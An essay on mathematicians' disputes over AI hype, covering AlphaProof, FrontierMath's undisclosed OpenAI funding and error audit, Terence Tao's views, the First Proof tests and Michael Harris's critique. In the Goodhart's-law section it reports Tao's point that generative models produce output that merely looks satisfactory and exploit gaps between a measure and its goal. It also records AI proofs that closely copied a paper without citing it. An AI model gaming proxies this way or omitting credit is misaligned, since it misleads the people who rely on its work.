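# Mathematicians on AI hype and AI's real contributions to mathematics

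## AlphaProof and FrontierMath: the announcements of 2024 and the objections to them

Since 2024, AI companies have announced repeated successes in mathematics, and mathematicians have argued about their significance. The debate often conflates capability (whether AI can do the mathematics), disclosure (whether the companies reveal enough for outsiders to judge their claims) and purpose (whether solving problems is what mathematics is for). Capability is no longer in serious doubt, since AI systems have solved major open problems, but disclosure and purpose remain in dispute. Much of the debate is about hype, meaning public claims that go beyond what the disclosed evidence supports. It began with two announcements in 2024, a contest result from Google DeepMind and a test score from OpenAI.

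### Proofs, proof assistants and benchmarks

A proof derives a statement from accepted starting points, with each step following from earlier ones. One example is the proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice a whole number, so the two numbers can be written as 2m and 2n. Their sum is 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is also twice a whole number. This argument covers every pair of even numbers, which testing examples could never do. Research proofs work the same way but can run to hundreds of pages, and their authors skip steps they expect a specialist to fill in. Other mathematicians then check the proof for gaps, but this is slow and they miss some.

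A proof assistant is a program that does this checking mechanically. The user writes the statement and the proof in a formal language, and the program checks that every step obeys the rules of logic. Lean is the most widely used proof assistant in this debate. A Lean user starts from a goal, a statement still to be proved, and enters commands called "tactics" that either prove the goal or replace it with simpler ones. In the example above, one tactic would unpack the definition of "even" to produce m and n, another would supply m + n as the number to double, and a third would do the algebra. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

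Formalization means rewriting a statement or proof in such a language. It matters who does it and how well, because Lean's guarantee covers only the statement as formalized. If someone mistranslates the problem, even a flawless Lean proof will prove a different statement from the one intended.

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for scoring and comparing AI models. The score means little if the model has had access to the answers, so testers often keep a hold-out set of problems whose solutions the developer never receives. A model that does much better on the problems its developer could see than on the held-out ones has probably benefited from a leak.

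Mathematics is a practical test for AI companies because answers are right or wrong, a computer can often check them, and the work needs no laboratory. Hard problems also require long chains of reasoning, where one mistake invalidates everything after it, and language models in 2024 were prone to such mistakes.

### AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading contest for school-age mathematicians. In July 2024 Google DeepMind reported in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* that two of its systems had together solved four of that year's six problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof, the more general system, solved two problems in algebra and one in number theory.

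AlphaProof joins a language model to AlphaZero, an algorithm that had earlier taught itself chess, shogi and Go through trial and reward, a method called reinforcement learning. AlphaProof is rewarded for a proof that passes Lean's check, as AlphaZero was for winning a game. The analogy with games is quite close. The open goals in Lean correspond to the position on the board, the possible proof steps correspond to moves, and the system searches for a sequence of steps that leaves no goals open.

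Training such a system takes a great many problems, and people had written comparatively little mathematics in Lean. DeepMind therefore fine-tuned its Gemini language model to translate ordinary problem statements into Lean, turning about a million informal problems into a large library of formal ones. The library needed only statements, which AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove. Every proof that Lean verified was used to train the language model further, which let AlphaProof solve harder problems. This training ran for weeks before the contest and covered millions of problems. It continued during the contest, when AlphaProof generated variations of each contest problem and learned from the ones it could prove, until it reached a full solution to the original.

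This design had a large advantage in a dispute about hype, because nobody had to trust DeepMind or the language model about whether the formal proofs were correct.

Each Olympiad problem is worth seven points, so four perfect solutions earned 28 out of 42. The threshold for gold was 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest of the contest, which only five contestants solved. The system solved neither combinatorics problem. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, marked the solutions under the Olympiad's rules. Gowers called the discovery of one non-obvious construction "very impressive, and well beyond what I thought was state of the art".

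The objections concerned the conditions under which the systems worked. Contestants read the problems in ordinary language and work in two sessions of 4.5 hours. People first translated the problems into formal language by hand for DeepMind's systems. The systems then solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, eight times as long as a contestant gets for all six. Gowers made this point on X at the time, adding that the human contestants would also have scored higher with that much time per problem.

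A "silver-medal standard" is not the same as a silver medal. The score fell in the silver range under the contest's marking rules, as DeepMind's headline claimed, but the system was not a contestant and did not keep to the contest's limits. DeepMind disclosed the hand translation and the three days in the same post as the score, so the charge of hype is rather weak against the company's own text. It is stronger against retellings that mentioned the medal but left out the conditions. DeepMind did not publish its full account of AlphaProof's method until November 2025, in *Nature*, almost sixteen months after the announcement.

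The argument about translation and time was out of date by July 2025, when Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported a gold-level score of 35 out of 42 with models that worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limits.

### FrontierMath and its undisclosed funder

Olympiad problems are hard but meant for teenagers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, wanted a test closer to research. According to The Decoder, more than 60 mathematicians wrote new problems for the resulting benchmark, FrontierMath, which Epoch announced in November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program rather than a proof. The program returns an answer, often a whole number, and Epoch's software compares it with the answer on file.

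Leading models scored under 2% on FrontierMath at its launch. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had scored 25.2%. A jump that large on unpublished problems looked like strong evidence, partly because outsiders thought only Epoch had the problems.

That belief was wrong, because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch did not mention this in its November paper and added an acknowledgement only on the day of the o3 presentation. In January 2025, as Fortune (2025) recounted, an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the connection to OpenAI. The non-disclosure agreements they had signed were meant to keep the problems secret. According to the post, most of the contributors believed that only Epoch would use their work.

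Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized. He said the contract with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure, and admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open, above all with the mathematicians. Later that month Epoch set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had both the statements and the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it could not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission, so OpenAI's competitors had no comparable access. For a hold-out set of 50 problems, OpenAI would receive only the statements.

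The clarification does not fit the apology very well, though both can be true. Epoch AI confirmed that it had needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, but wrote that the agreement "did not prevent us from disclosing to our contributors" that an AI company was sponsoring the work. The contract therefore explains why contributors never heard the name OpenAI, but not why many were never told that an AI company was paying. Mathematicians with doubts about the industry would presumably have wanted to know that. Besiroglu had already conceded that Epoch told some contributors about the industry funding but failed to do so systematically.

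Epoch was also imprecise about the hold-out set. In the apology, Besiroglu wrote in the present tense that the set "enables us to independently verify model capabilities", but in the clarification Epoch was still "finalizing" it. Nobody could therefore independently check OpenAI's 25.2% score when the company announced it. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said at the time that the score looked genuine but that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

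The remaining safeguard was OpenAI's verbal agreement not to train its models on the problems. Critics asked for this in writing, which would have made the agreement easier to enforce but not easier to verify. Even without training on the problems, a developer that can run a benchmark in-house as often as it likes can tune a model to the test by using the scores to choose between versions. Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied that the company had done either, saying that it downloaded the problems long after fixing the training data and looked at o3's results only after choosing the final version. The denial is specific and quite plausible, given how little time passed between the writing of the problems and the announcement. Outsiders still had to take it on trust, though, which an independent benchmark is meant to make unnecessary.

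Epoch had a reasonable case for taking the money. Hundreds of expert-written problems are expensive, Epoch had approached several possible funders, and OpenAI contributed both money and technical expertise. Epoch also argued that industry sponsorship makes a benchmark more influential. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they started work, and its FrontierMath pages now carry a notice about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows that when xAI paid for an evaluation of Grok 4 in 2025, Epoch disclosed the payment alongside the result and said it had signed no non-disclosure agreement.

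### What Epoch's own tests found

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Epoch tested it. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that the result was well below the December figure. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* put the score at about 10%.

Epoch listed several possible explanations for the gap. OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold (the software around a model that lets it run code and retry) or more computing time per problem. It had also tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different benchmark and had tested o3 before release, said that the public o3 was a different model from the one it had tested and that every released version used less computing power. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said that the company had optimized the released version for speed and everyday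 use. OpenAI's December presentation had included a second, lower score that agrees with Epoch's measurement.

None of this suggests that OpenAI invented the 25.2%. But the score was for a system that no customer could use, run under conditions that OpenAI had not spelled out, and most people heard only the number. This seems a clearer case of hype than anything in the AlphaProof announcement.

Epoch eventually published hold-out results, which help test whether access to the answers helped OpenAI's models, though the results were for later models. By then Epoch had expanded the benchmark. Tiers 1 to 3 held the original 300 problems, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and a new Tier 4 held 50 research-level problems. Excluding the few problems that Epoch made public, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 28 of 48 in Tier 4. The figures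 below come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| OpenAI model | Problems | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its models should do better in the third column than in the fourth, but on Tier 4 they did worse. An earlier test of GPT-5 Pro had a similar result. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight Tier 4 problems the model solved were in the held-out set, although that set is the smaller one. The lower tiers do show a gap in the direction that training on the solutions would produce. But with only 53 held-out problems there, a gap of ten percentage points is about 1.3 standard errors, which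 chance easily produces, and Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps statistically significant. These results are evidence against cheating by the later models. They don't settle whether there was cheating with the o3 of December 2024, but they weaken the worst suspicions about its score.

Another objection was that FrontierMath scores were hard to interpret even if everyone acted in good faith. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argued that some problems had turned out to need few ideas and to be unexpectedly simple for an AI. A reader who cannot see the problems therefore cannot tell whether a rise from 30% to 60% reflects deeper reasoning or just more of the simple problems being solved.

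Epoch AI collected comments from the mathematicians who wrote the problems, and these support this up to a point. Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics, judged two AI solutions valid but noted that both took numerical shortcuts that the problems were not meant to allow. Another contributor thought that models kept failing one problem because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it, whereas a mathematician would have had to try and would have found that the truth was subtler. If a benchmark grades only final answers, a model loses no credit for an unproved assumption that happens to be right. However, the topologist Joel Hass responded to a correct solution by proposing a harder version of the problem, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved that too.

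### The audit of 2026 and the scores since

The largest defect in FrontierMath turned out to be that many of its problems were faulty, which had nothing to do with OpenAI. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate of the share with errors. In May 2026 it posted a notice on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. On 12 June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version and a final count, given in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that was higher still.

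| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Corrections and removals affected 147 of the 350 problems (42%). The experts who wrote and vetted them had missed most of these errors for well over a year.

An error of this kind usually lowers scores, because a model's correct answer doesn't match the wrong one on file. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reported that the Tier 4 score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from about 35% to 72.5% after the corrections, while the ranking of models stayed much the same. In this respect, FrontierMath had understated what AI could do, contrary to what its critics suspected in early 2025. Their complaint about disclosure was still sound, because whether Epoch should have told its contributors who was paying does not depend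 on how good o3 was.

The best score on the corrected Tier 4 has since reached 100%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, a page comparing GPT-5 with other models. GPT-5 itself, which led Epoch's overall ranking on its release in August 2025, has 22%. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which copies Epoch's data, credits the full score to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in late September 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 97.6% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 95%. Astra's score means it missed one of the 41 problems now in the private part of Tier 4.

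Even at this level, the reporting of scores caused trouble. When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, it announced that the model "saturates" FrontierMath Tier 4. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the launch post and found that the score listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had changed, while Astra's had not. Claude's score was 87.8% (36 of 41 problems) in the first copy, 78% (32) three hours later and 83% (34) the next day. According to LLM Reference, Epoch's own run gave 87.8%, OpenAI's original figure.

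OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points and that its changes were fixes to give the best estimate of each model's performance. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, did not find late changes unusual, but wanted companies to report what had changed in the test whenever they revise a score. OpenAI's December 2024 score for o3 would not have met this modest standard either.

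Epoch AI designed its next benchmark to avoid several of these flaws. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems, all still open in August 2026, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose from the large collection left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, which removes the uncertainty about computing power that affected the o3 score. Nobody knew the answers when Epoch set the test, so there is no answer key for a sponsor to see or an author to get wrong. The problems are written in Lean, so a machine can check the proofs, as it did for AlphaProof. The benchmark also shares AlphaProof's weakness, because someone must still make sure that each Lean statement matches what Erdős meant.

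## Terence Tao's view: test the claims, and ask what mathematics is for

Terence Tao is a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles. In 2006 he won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. He uses AI in his own work, and OpenAI has publicized his praise for current models. Yet in September 2026 he signed a declaration that AI companies are harming mathematics. These positions are compatible because Tao separates the question of what AI can do from the question of what mathematicians should want from it.

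### How Tao's judgement changed

In a 2023 essay for a Microsoft collection, Tao predicted that the AI of 2026, if used properly, would be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research. The models available then were far from that. In September 2024 he tried a newer OpenAI model on difficult problems and compared it to "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", as Nicholson (2026) recalled in *Terence Tao*. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao called 2025 the year when AI "really started being useful for many different tasks".

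By March 2026 Tao considered the models "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics. The phrase comes from Nicholson's article on OpenAI's site, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in that assessment. But OpenAI also published a summary of a discussion in which Tao was more guarded, saying that AI could help with the many lesser-known problems, especially those with easily verified answers, while frontier research still depended on human judgment.

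The 2023 forecast was about right on the date but underestimated the models, which were solving major problems by autumn 2026. The word "trustworthy" has proved less accurate, since the models still often fail to credit the work they rely on.

### Proof assistants and large collaborations

Tao was interested in machine checking before the current AI models existed. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes a November 2014 panel where he predicted that mathematicians might one day work in groups of hundreds, with computers instead of human referees checking the results. The other panelists were incredulous.

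The obstacle to such groups is that co-authors need to trust each other's work, and nobody can do that with hundreds of strangers. A proof assistant removes this problem. The organizers can split a proof into small statements and accept proofs of them from professors, amateurs or language models, because Lean checks each one.

Tao tried this on a large scale in the Equational Theories Project, which he launched in September 2024. The project examined the laws that an operation on two objects can obey, and whether one law implies another. For example, the commutative law says that x∘y = y∘x, and the associative law says that x∘(y∘z) = (x∘y)∘z. The first does not imply the second. If x∘y is the average of x and y, the operation is commutative, because the order of the numbers doesn't matter. But it isn't associative, because 0∘(0∘4) = 0∘2 = 1, while (0∘0)∘4 = 0∘4 = 2.

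The project listed 4,694 laws, essentially all those that use the operation at most four times, and asked the same question about every ordered pair, for a total of 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. Dozens of people and several automated provers settled them, and Lean checked the answers. Older theorem-proving software did most of the machine work, and the language models of the time contributed little.

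Tao has since come to see a drawback to work on this scale. In an October 2026 interview that McBurnett (2026) quotes in *After the heroes*, he said that mathematics was moving into "an industrial era" and that "some things are being lost".

### A claim with blanks in it

Tao gave the fullest account of his position in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (August 2026), an essay based on his lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians. It asks how mathematicians should respond to AI. The answer depends partly on what AI can do, and "AI can do research mathematics" is too vague to be true or false. Tao replaces that claim with a template he calls the "AI Capability Conjecture": soon, some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Each "some" is a blank to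 fill in, and the table fills in five of them for two invented examples.

| Blank | Modest claim | Sweeping claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1,000 per problem | $10 per problem |
| Supervision | A specialist guides each attempt | None |
| Field | Combinatorics | All of mathematics |
| Success rate | 1 problem in 20 | 9 problems in 10 |
| Quality | A draft that needs rewriting | Ready to publish |

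A company could announce either version as "AI solves research problems", even though evidence for the modest claim barely supports the sweeping one. OpenAI's first report of o3's FrontierMath score had this problem, since it gave the success rate but not the cost.

Tao complains that most of the public evidence is incomplete. Companies announce their successes but not their failures, and they often don't disclose the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computing power used, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. Readers of a press release therefore may not be able to tell whether a system solves every problem it tries or only one in a hundred.

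Some reports do better by giving the total number of problems as well as the number solved. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, solved four open Erdős problems on its own in a study of 700. The result would sound much more impressive without the total. OpenAI's mass release of proofs in October 2026 partly met Tao's demand. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company disclosed that it had attempted about 4,000 problems, with results on 372, but published its prompts for only ten.

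### First Proof

The only results on AI capability that Tao's essay cites come from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI on problems from their own unpublished research. In February 2026, eleven of them posted ten lemmas (intermediate results used in a larger proof), along with encrypted answers. They wanted to know how AI performs "without an expert in the loop" (*First Proof*, 2026).

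Nobody could answer that from the first round. It was open to anyone for a week, and participants ran their own systems, so there was no way to verify how much a person had helped. The organizers did not grade the solutions or give an official score. Judgements of correctness came from an informal online discussion.

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the entire second batch themselves, as *First Proof Second Batch* describes. Contributors supplied ten problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages and promised not to work for AI companies during the project. Each AI system had 24 hours and one attempt, with no human input, on servers that First Proof controlled. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 solutions, which were labelled with animal names instead of the systems' names. At least two specialists read each solution.

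For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing solution, meaning one that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. On a problem about random processes, one system found an approach that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on one problem in metric geometry. Costs varied far more than the range in Tao's summary, "tens to hundreds of dollars per problem."

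| System | Developer | Cost per problem | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | $8–16 | $117 |
| Momus | Princeton | $61–198 | $1,014 |
| ProofCouncil | Team led from ETH Zurich | $36–951 | $3,186 (nine problems) |
| Moonshot Harness | UCLA | $189–757 | $4,799 |

All but ChatGPT are harnesses, programs that call existing models many times and check their work.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that seven out of ten is the combined result of four systems, not a 70% score for any one of them. This is correct in principle but makes little difference here, because First Proof's later figures imply that ProofCouncil alone answered seven correctly (ChatGPT answered five). Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, gave the best system six or seven.

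Disagreement among the referees is a bigger problem. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reused the referee reports, dropped one error-prone system, and found that the referees agreed on only 16 of the remaining 30 or so proofs. The choice of problems also distorts the result. The test is harder than a random sample of lemmas because contributors tried the problems on several leading models beforehand, and the models solved none of the final ten. But the page limit makes the test easier than much of research.

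Two solutions to a geometry problem passed even though they closely followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, down to the labels in the argument, and did not cite it. One referee, whose identity Abouzaid and colleagues say readers can guess, found this "pretty shocking". The referees also complained that solutions covered routine steps in meticulous detail and the hardest ones too briefly.

Tao's essay does not mention that he was one of the principal investigators of the UCLA system. It should have, given what it asks of others, though the First Proof team ran the tests and the referees did not know whose work they were reading. First Proof also takes donations from OpenAI and Anthropic. It disclosed this funding in the same document as the results, which Epoch AI did not do for the original FrontierMath.

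These results were soon out of date. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) reported on a third batch, in which ProofCouncil answered nine of ten problems correctly for $1,888 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven for $36. Every problem was solved by at least one system. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the other systems' results: MerLean, another harness, solved four; Anthropic's Siege solved three and declined to answer five; and Humanize, built on a model that anyone can download, solved none. Because the problems and the scoring had changed, the improvement since June can only be measured roughly.

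Most of Tao's blanks can now be filled in for Astra: it cost under $4 per problem, worked without supervision, covered a broad range of fields, and got seven of ten problems right. Quality was the weak point, since referees found the citations adequate in only four of its ten solutions. The test measures only whether AI can prove statements that a person has already chosen and proved. Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledged in June that they had no way to measure whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

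### Why solved problems are a proxy

Tao leaves open how capable AI will become and asks readers to assume, for the rest of the essay, that it will soon handle a reasonable fraction of research tasks at a reasonable cost, whether or not they like the prospect. He then asks what mathematicians are trying to achieve.

Tao lists solving problems as one goal of mathematics, along with developing theories, understanding the world, training the next generation and sustaining a community. These goals used to advance together. Someone working on a hard problem might invent a technique, other people would study it, students would learn it, and eventually it would appear in textbooks. Solved problems were easy to count, so they served as a proxy for progress on the other goals.

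The danger is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Exam scores, for instance, become a worse measure of what pupils understand once teachers drill them for that exam alone. Tao gives two reasons to expect this effect from AI. Generative models optimize for output that looks satisfactory, so they are good at finding gaps between a measure and the thing it measures. AI companies also have a financial incentive to pursue results that are easy to demonstrate and quote.

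The financial reason seems stronger. Lean checks that a proof is correct and doesn't just look correct, so the technical worry applies less to formally checked proofs. But proof assistants don't check whether anyone has learned anything, and a company can profit from the headline even if no one has.

The link to training may already be weakening. Ranade (2026), in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, describes a student who used to be motivated but no longer feels like making an effort "now that all the models can do everything with just a prompt". One anecdote doesn't establish a trend, but a count of solved problems would miss this kind of damage.

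### From a proof to a textbook

To show what the proxy leaves out, Tao starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible and revises it each time it fails, arriving at five stages.

The first goal is to generate proofs. If that were the only goal, false proofs would count as successes, and mathematicians with public email addresses already receive a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. Proofs therefore also need to be verified, which proof assistants have made much faster.

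A proof can be verified without anyone understanding it. When Tao wrote, the online database of Erdős problems already held dozens of AI-generated submissions. For many of them, no expert had volunteered to check the argument, and some submitters admitted that they were not qualified to check it themselves. He warned that the same could soon happen with a major result. Three months later, in November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no traditional paper. Programs confirmed it within a day or so. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent advocate of Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

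Exposition is therefore the third stage. Tao expects AI to improve at it, but he thinks a proof can also be too polished. Human authors leave traces of difficulty, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which show readers where to slow down. His example is a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that frustrated him badly as a young man. He learned how Bourgain thought by working through such papers.

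The next stage is acceptance, when other mathematicians absorb a result and use it in their own work. Authors can help by describing their insights and false starts, but they cannot absorb the result for their readers. Journals depend on unpaid referees for much of this work. The slowest stage, which Tao calls canonicalization, turns a result into textbook material, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". He considers this stage the most valuable and points out that AI models learned their mathematics from the material it produces.

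AI speeds up the early stages of mathematical work far more than the later ones, so proofs pile up waiting for people to explain them, then referee them, then work them into the theory. Tao calls this the move from proof scarcity to proof abundance. Journals, prizes and hiring all treat a new proof as rare and give most of the credit to whoever finds it.

He would give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and organizing results. For specific rules, he points to the Leiden Declaration, a June 2026 statement on AI that the International Mathematical Union endorsed. He also proposes that if authors can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result, with proper attribution, they should not publish it, even if a computer has verified it. By this standard, the Riemann proof was probably still incomplete when it appeared.

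### What AI has left unsolved

Tao revised his message in response to events. In *Math 2.0* (2026), he explains that he had planned an October lecture at Caltech titled "Machine Assisted Proof" but then changed it significantly. In the slides, he writes that most problems at the current frontier of mathematics remain unsolved "even with massive computational expenditure", despite the impression press releases give.

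OpenAI's October release supports the first half of that claim, since more than 90% of the problems attempted produced no reported result. It is weaker evidence for the second half, because Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use. That is far from massive, and more computing time might have solved more problems. Progress was also fast, and the Riemann hypothesis was resolved about six weeks after the lecture.

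Tao argues more generally that mathematics is infinite and will always have a frontier. This is true, but it would still be true if AI did all the exploring, so it offers human mathematicians little reassurance. His remarks at Harvard in November were more to the point. FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "still cannot write a good textbook" and that the way it solves problems "does not produce human understanding". He also said AI might make it possible to try one method on a thousand problems and see where it works, which would now take a thousand graduate students.

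### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, made a similar argument in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Tao posted on his blog. The signatories range from Pierre Deligne, who won the medal in 1978, to Yu Deng, who won it in 2026. They stated as fact what Tao had asked readers to assume in August, that AI can solve major outstanding problems in many fields. They objected to companies using such problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

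They also complained that companies often announce solutions before anyone has written them up properly, isolated the new ideas or credited earlier work. First Proof's findings on citation strongly support this complaint. The warning that mass production of answers "could destroy fertile ground" has less support, because it is a forecast about how people will behave.

The declaration demands urgent action without specifying any. The medallists had drafted it after about a week of discussion, and Tao regretted that they had no time to consult more widely.

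Some mathematicians who work with AI are more optimistic about its output. Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, writes that the systems "are already producing beautiful new ideas" and do far more than impressive calculations. Sahai was also a principal investigator of the UCLA system, but First Proof's referees did find some novel arguments. If AI proofs contain good ideas, mathematicians can still learn from a problem that AI has solved, but too few people have time to read the proofs.

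### Did mathematicians move the goal?

Mathematicians stressed the importance of understanding before machines began to beat them at proofs. In a 1994 essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the Fields medallist William Thurston denied that mathematicians were trying to meet an "abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". He measured success by whether their work helped people think more clearly about mathematics. In a 2007 paper, Tao described how the goals of mathematics support one another.

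The profession, however, has largely rewarded proofs. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, writes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that outsiders "can be forgiven" for equating mathematics with proofs when the most celebrated work consists of them. One of his examples is Timothy Gowers, who spent about half his working time for some five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a guide to the whole subject. Gowers said that winning a Fields Medal had made him feel freer to take on such work. The charge of moving the goal is therefore largely right about what institutions rewarded, though it is wrong about what leading mathematicians said they valued.

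Sanderson proposes replacing proofs as the measure with the "motivated explanation". A proof can open with a definition that seems to come from nowhere, but a motivated explanation must first show why the definition is needed. It may begin with a wrong idea and show why it fails. Readers can judge an explanation by asking whether it is clear where each new idea came from. Sanderson concedes that this test is partly subjective, and that he has an obvious bias as an advocate of exposition who makes videos for a living.

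The more serious problem is that AI systems may also learn to write good motivated explanations, since these are texts too. If universities counted them as they have counted theorems, Goodhart's law would apply again. Tao's expert-talk test is harder to pass using AI because it tests a person. It is also much slower, since somebody has to sit through the talk, and a field with too many proofs already has too few people to do that.

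## Michael Harris's view: the AI industry's aims conflict with those of mathematics

Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University, agrees with Tao that mathematicians seek understanding and that solved problems are a poor measure of it. But he criticizes the AI industry much more harshly. He argues that companies seeking a return on their investment have aims that conflict with those of mathematics, and that better models would not remove the conflict.

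Harris's newsletter, Silicon Reckoner, covers the mechanization of mathematics and the politics around it. In March 2025 he posted slides titled "Mechanization of mathematics: who decides?" and, nine days later, a birthday message from Azat Miftakhov, a mathematician held as a political prisoner. In April he began publishing his own benchmark, and on 26 July he posted the full list of questions. He introduced it by regretting that the ability to think no longer seems so obviously "the mark of the human animal". He apparently wanted to show what the usual benchmarks leave out, since he later complained that they all consist of context-specific problems.

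### The argument from Go

Harris made his fullest case in June 2026, in an essay for Boston Review called "Knowledge Collapse". The title comes from a paper by economists led by Daron Acemoglu. In their model, heavy reliance on AI can end up destroying all human knowledge in the long run. Harris thinks a collapse of mathematical publishing is the more immediate risk, because referees cannot keep up with plausible papers generated by language models.

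He begins with an argument that has circulated among mathematicians. People said AI would never master Go, and then AlphaZero did. Go is a game, and so is mathematics, so AI will master mathematics too. Harris rewrites this in symbols to separate its form from its subject. If Γ is the set of games, G is Go, M is mathematics and S means "solves", the argument runs:

- Some AI system S G.
- G belongs to Γ.
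- M belongs to Γ.
- Therefore some AI system S M.

The conclusion does not follow, because the argument lacks a premise that what holds for one member of Γ holds for the others. The same reasoning would show that 3 is even, since 2 is even and both 2 and 3 are prime.

Harris is right that the argument is invalid, but its conclusion could still be true, and the argument can be improved. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) recounts that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton regards mathematics as a closed system with rules, like chess and Go. This nearly supplies the missing premise, because being a closed system with rules is what makes a game suitable for AI. Searching for a proof in Lean has this property, which is why AlphaProof could borrow its method from a game-playing program, but choosing definitions and questions does not, because no rule determines which ones are worthwhile.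 For proofs, the analogy hardly matters any more, since the solutions of 2026 are direct evidence of what AI can do.

### Understanding, money and free sharing

Harris argues that mathematicians want to know why a statement is true, while the AI industry wants reasoning it can sell. He quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describing intelligence as a utility that people will buy "on a meter". To illustrate the mathematicians' side, he turns to 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used 1,200 hours of computing to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Few people doubted the calculations, but critics objected that nobody could understand a proof when part of it was inside a machine.

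Harris applied the same reasoning to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when he wrote. He argued that numerical checks had already confirmed it well enough for any commercial purpose, so companies must want a proof as a trophy to attract investors. He also described the kind of proof many mathematicians dreaded, a million-line AI proof that would mark the defeat of human understanding. The huge Lean proof that followed in November closely matched the form he had foreseen. Pagel (2026) notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that it came with a four-page announcement.

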